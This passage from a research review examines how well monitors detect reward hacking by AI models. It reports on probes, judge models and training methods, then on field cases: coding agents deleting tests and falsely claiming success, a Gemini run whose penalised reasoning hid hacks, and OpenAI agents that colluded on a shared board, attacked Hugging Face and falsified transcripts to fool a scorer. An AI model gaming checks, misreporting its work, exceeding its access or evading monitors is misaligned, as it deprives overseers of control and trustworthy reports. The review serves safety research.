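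The biography probe caught 68% of hacks in the data used to train it but only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's own training. Easier prompts and screening made its results slightly worse. Wong and colleagues write that no intervention fully removed hacking without some loss of performance. All their results come from one 4-billion-parameter model and from loopholes they could label exactly. A larger model might find subtler hacks, and a developer would rarely have such exact labels for choosing a threshold.

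### Using a verdict without changing the reward

Ward and colleagues propose a method that uses the monitor without changing the reward. They add two adapters, which are small sets of new parameters, to the model and train only those. Attempts that the monitor doesn't flag update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only one, which they remove after training.

A detectable hack keeps earning full reward under this method, so training doesn't push the model toward one that the monitor misses. During training on the arithmetic puzzles, Qwen3-8B used the detectable hack in up to 38% of attempts. Removing the adapter cut all kinds of hacking almost to zero. On a version of the puzzles where the model couldn't cheat, its solve rate was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

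When both adapters learned from every attempt, the model still hacked about 22% of the time after one was removed. The method also needs a second training environment, similar in structure to the first, where the model can't hack. Ward and colleagues used LeetCode problems. Training on those problems alone didn't teach the model to hack, but it improved the model's puzzle-solving only slightly.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, notes that a monitor can be useful early in training but fail to detect hacking later, and that the reinforcement-learning results are limited to small models and simple monitors. The monitor in the puzzle experiment caught the most common hack perfectly. If a monitor missed much of a model's usual hacking from the start, both adapters would learn from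 the missed attempts, and removing one adapter might leave a good deal of hacking.

### Monitors kept out of training

A developer who trains a model against one monitor could keep a second monitor out of training and use it to check the result. Because the model gets no feedback from the second monitor, one might expect that monitor to remain accurate.

Wong and colleagues found that a model trained against one judge can learn to produce answers that other language models also misjudge. They took three training runs in which Qwen3 235B was the judge and its accuracy fell by 43%, then gave the same answers to three judges that had played no part in training. Accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1.

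The 95% intervals are wide (12% to 48% for GLM 5.1), and the judges all used the same prompt. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger or better-prompted judges might not have failed. Even so, the result undermines the assumption that a reserve monitor is independent because nobody trained on it. Two language models can share weaknesses, and it is hard to predict which pairs of monitors will fail together.

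The same problem can affect probes. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models evaded probes they had never been trained against. A reserve monitor is more useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence from the training monitor, such as hidden tests. The developer also has to use it sparingly, because choosing among many training runs by its score would select for runs it misjudges.

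### When the monitor reports almost nothing

A monitor that flags fewer runs as training proceeds could mean that hacking has stopped or that the monitor no longer detects it. Suppose 10% of runs are hacks, and the monitor catches 90% of them with a 2% false positive rate. It then flags about 11% of all runs. That figure would fall to 2% if hacking disappeared, but also if 90% of runs became hacks and the monitor caught only 2% of them.

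Zhou and Tao cite a 2025 OpenAI finding that penalising suspicious reasoning can remove the visible evidence of hacking faster than the hacking itself. Their own experiment shows that a low score can carry little information. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on short Python problems with one visible test each, and used hidden tests to measure how often a program passed only the visible one.

Two of their monitors adapted the truncated-reasoning test, but measured how often the early answer matched the model's final answer instead of how often it earned the reward. One cut the reasoning at five points, and the other cut it once, after the first quarter. Early matches counted as suspicious because the main exploit was to write the expected result into the program. The third monitor was an activation probe. On a fixed set of examples from an unmonitored training run, the three monitors had AUCs of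 0.73 to 0.78.

Zhou and Tao trained the model three times against each monitor. In all six runs with a truncation monitor, the median suspicion score at the end was exactly zero. The share of final programs that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one was 9% to 16% in three of these runs and 88% to 94% in the other three. Both outcomes occurred with each of the two truncation monitors, although the runs for each monitor differed only in the random seed.

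Average scores were no more helpful than medians. With the single-cut monitor, the run that ended in near-total hacking averaged 0.02, while the two with much less hacking averaged 0.13 and 0.15. A developer who chose the model with the lowest average would have picked the one that hacked the most.

This is partly because the penalty applied only to attempts whose score was above the average for the same problem. If every attempt had the same low score, none was penalized, even if all were hacks. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that this made scores near zero easy to reach. But the penalty rule doesn't explain why such different rates of hacking would produce the same score.

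The probe failed because the training software read it at the wrong place in the text. The researchers had checked it at the end of the model's code, but the software read it after an added exchange in which the model was asked whether its response was truthful and gave a scripted answer. The probe's score there was about one billionth from the first recorded step and hardly varied, so the penalty had almost no effect. All three training runs ended with 95% to 97% hacking, close to the 98% in the single run without a monitor. A developer could catch this kind of mistake by running some known hacks through the exact software used in training and checking that their scores differ from those of honest work.

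The experiment had only three runs per monitor, too few to establish how often each outcome occurs. The researchers also only weakly restricted how far the model could move from its starting point. They report that in another group's earlier work, honest behaviour emerged when both this restriction and the penalty were stronger. Training against a monitor can therefore have a better outcome than it did in this experiment, but the monitor's score can't confirm that it has.

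Only the hidden tests distinguished the two outcomes, and they are also an imperfect measure because each problem has only two. In one of the high-hacking runs, 86 of the 113 programs counted as hacks didn't contain the usual exploit, and Zhou and Tao haven't determined what those programs did instead.

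## Evidence from deployed agents and developers' own training runs

In the experiments, researchers usually built the loopholes and could work out which runs used them. Nobody has that information in ordinary use, so developers and users can count only the misbehaviour that a monitor or a person noticed. These cases can show that agents misbehave in a particular way during real work and, if reviewers remove the false alarms, set a minimum for how often they do it. Nobody can calculate a monitor's true positive rate from them, because the number of cases it missed is unknown.

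### Ordinary coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Somewhat more than half came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang looked for two behaviours, overselling success and monitor evasion. An agent oversells success when it makes overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work, such as declaring an incomplete task done. Monitor evasion means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission.

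Neither behaviour is strictly reward hacking, because an ordinary session has no computed score. The closest equivalent to a proxy reward is the user's impression that the work is finished, and both behaviours can improve that impression without improving the work.

In one session, the agent had to update a set of tests and deleted one that it couldn't convert. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, then gave the user a summary with a tick beside "Integration Tests Converted". The summary alone would have misled the user, but a monitor reading the reasoning would almost certainly have noticed the deletion. In other severe cases, agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work, or reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then did so anyway.

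Zhang chose the two behaviours after reading individual sessions. Claude Fable turned an informal description of each, together with annotated transcripts, into a detailed rubric. The researchers reviewed the rubrics and rewrote them by hand where necessary. A language model then applied them to every session and recorded whether each behaviour was present, whether that was a tough call, and whether the case was severe. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant (blatant and persistent, or with evidence of malicious intent) or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production. Two further rounds of refinement followed, mainly to remove false positives among the severe cases.

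| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The study's headline figure of about 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both collections, each rate is about 1.1%. Zhang warns against using the data to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Any single rate should be treated with similar caution, because the large gap between the two collections could come from the users, the tasks or the models.

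When misbehaviour is this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. A judge that wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest sessions would have produced the same figure for monitor evasion even if no agent had ever evaded a monitor. The judge's false positive rate was probably not much above 0.1% on Transluce's own sessions, where it flagged at most one of 3,671 for severe monitor evasion. But it may have been higher on the public sessions, where the researchers knew less about what each user had permitted. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, which ran automated judges over 50,000 random user prompts from Google's AI Studio, cautions that many of the positives are probably false.

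The number of missed cases is harder to estimate. If the judge caught only half of the severe monitor evasion in the public sessions, the real rate there would be nearly 4%. Rules that reduce false positives also tend to make a judge miss more real cases. A judge that reads transcripts also can't detect misbehaviour that leaves no trace in them.

### What users notice

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents. The published part contains 3,607 reports from sources such as GitHub issues and Hacker News, and a language model sorted them into categories. The collection gives some idea of what users notice, but it can't show how common any kind of incident is, because nobody has verified the reports and there is no count of sessions without incidents.

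Users mostly notice agents doing too much. The largest category, overeagerness, has 1,566 reports, and 622 reports describe destructive actions. Only 217 are labeled reward hacking and 45 test tampering, though a report can have several labels. This difference is probably at least partly because users discover a deleted folder when they next look for it, while a weakened test produces a passing result, which gives them no reason to investigate. About four in five reports involve negligible or minor harm, so the shortage of test-tampering reports isn't simply because people report only disasters.

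### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers can see more than users because they can examine a model's reasoning throughout training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

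During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. A developer who only searched the reasoning for admissions might well have concluded that the penalty had taught the model to stop cheating.

By contrast, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The table shows what these changes would mean for every 100 hacks at the start, assuming the number of hacks also rose by 26%.

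| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% fall is larger because it measures how often certain terms appeared, not how many hacks the model mentioned. The model may have used fewer of these terms even when it still mentioned a hack. A monitor that relied only on mentions could have caught at most 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end.

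In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But two runs are too few to measure how much the result varies by chance, and in Zhou and Tao's experiment a different random seed completely changed the outcome.

Google could count the unmentioned hacks only because the solutions had recognisable features. Any hack with an ordinary-looking solution and reasoning that showed no sign of hacking would be missing from both rows of the table, so the final share of unmentioned hacks could be higher than 36.4%. It could also be lower if some honest solutions had the same features.

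The effect was much stronger than when Guan and colleagues penalised a model for mentioning reward hacking, perhaps because the model in Google's run discussed hacking often enough for the penalty to change what it wrote.

Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy removes one cause of silent hacking, but not all. About one hack in nine was already silent at the start of the run, and in Yan and Hewitt's experiments most hacks went unmentioned even though nobody had penalised the reasoning.

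A developer may also not know how well a model can control its reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet. If a model scores high, reasoning that shows no sign of reward hacking is weaker evidence that it worked honestly, though the score doesn't show that the model hides anything in ordinary use.

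### The Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they left plenty of written evidence, but OpenAI did not find out in time. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of data as proof. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

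The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype the company did not intend to release.

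Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every task. They didn't rely on it, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the proof in an unintended way. They spent the next few days trying to get a cheat past this check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

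As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents put most of their effort into deceiving a monitor that didn't exist. In the training experiments, a model gradually learned to evade a monitor because the monitor affected its reward. The agents here worked out from a published description of the benchmark that something might be reading their transcripts, and began planning around it within a single run.

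The first message on the board dates from the evening of 8 July, and the attack began on 11 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. By then most of the agents involved had long since stopped running, so detection could help only with investigating the breach and preventing a repeat.

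Much of what the agents wrote was explicit. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board, and agents joined the attack after recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Language models are good at detecting misbehaviour this obvious, as Gabor and colleagues found with unambiguous coding hacks. The delay therefore seems to have depended more on whether a monitor was checking these runs, and whether anyone acted on its output, than on how well a monitor could have interpreted them. OpenAI says that part of its investigation was to find out why its existing safeguards failed.

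However, the agents researched ways to change their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified passages. All the falsification they found was small in scale, but they may have missed some. Tests on recorded runs generally assume that the transcript is a true record of what the agent did. If the agent can change it, even a monitor that reads it perfectly can reach the wrong verdict. Logs that the agent can't alter, such as the host-side records that Zheng and colleagues used, would guard against this. Gans and Holden, who attribute the incident to weak penalties and predictable scoring, also consider it essential that evidence survive attempts at concealment.

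The records were difficult to interpret even after the event. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to analyze. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, though some of that went to experiments. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their message classifier was so poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that they merged the two categories. They also thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

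The data are also missing a small part of the agents' communication. The investigation covered only the period up to 13 July and left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

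News reports in December 2026, including *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), said that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat than others. Their figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

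Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the method in more detail. The scenarios belong to 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This is clearly bad behaviour, but some researchers would call it overreach rather than reward hacking.

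The figures below come from Gray Swan, Faisal and InternetUA's Ukrainian news article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
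| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Better concealment is very unlikely to explain the largest differences between models. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the detector would have to miss about 99% of its cheating to produce a score of 0.8%. In scenarios like the one with the shared files, software can check whether the file still exists, whatever the agent writes in its reasoning.

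The small differences in score could come from how often the detector catches each model's cheating. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cheated in 5% of runs, a detector that caught 16% of Astra's cheating and 82% of Fable's would produce their published scores. This is somewhat concerning because OpenAI found the earlier GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than its predecessor. A detector that depended on the model's written reasoning could therefore make such a model look more honest than it is, while one that checked files and logs would be less vulnerable. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check how much each result depends on what the agent writes.

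Averaging over scenarios adds more uncertainty. If a model cheated in only one of the 25 scenarios, it would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of the runs there and 4% if it cheated in all of them. The gap between the first two models in the table could thus come from a single scenario.

The wording of the task can have a much bigger effect. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its "ability to play chess" and left a chess program within reach. Astra used the program in all 20 runs, won 19 games, drew the other and never disclosed the help in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of the model's own ability as its own knowledge and reasoning. Astra used the program in none of the next five runs and lost them all. Zero uses in five runs is compatible with a real rate of up to about 45%, which is still a clear drop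 from 100%. Astra may not have seen using the program as cheating in the first 20 runs. Its failure to disclose the program is harder to excuse, and a reader who saw only the final output would not have known that Astra had used it.

A model may also cheat less only because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Even a perfect detector would not help, because the cheating would not occur during the test.

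Low scores on cheating benchmarks also aren't new. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and definitions differ. Showing that models are improving requires running old and new models from the same developer on the same test. The results for the two Google models in the table are consistent with improvement, but one pair is weak evidence for a trend.

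### What the laboratory tests leave out

The laboratory figures measure how well a monitor judges the runs it receives. In deployment, the monitor also has to receive the run, and someone has to act on the alert. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks but covers only half of an operator's runs, it catches at most 45% of all hacks. If reviewers reach only two-thirds of the alerts before the agent finishes, at most 30% of hacks get a response in time. In the Hugging Face incident, apparently none did, however readable the transcripts were.

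Laboratory tests also mostly judge each run separately. The agents in that incident divided their work among hundreds of runs, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. A monitor that saw only one of those runs might find an odd experiment with no obvious benefit to the agent. Wijk and colleagues could follow the larger projects because they had the messages as well as the transcripts.

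The field evidence can neither confirm nor contradict the laboratory results on subtle exploits. Wang and colleagues planted a wrong answer, so they could confirm that a model had copied it. Transluce's judge had no such check, and neither did the users who filed complaints. An agent that copied a correct answer and wrote a convincing explanation would count as an honest success in both collections.
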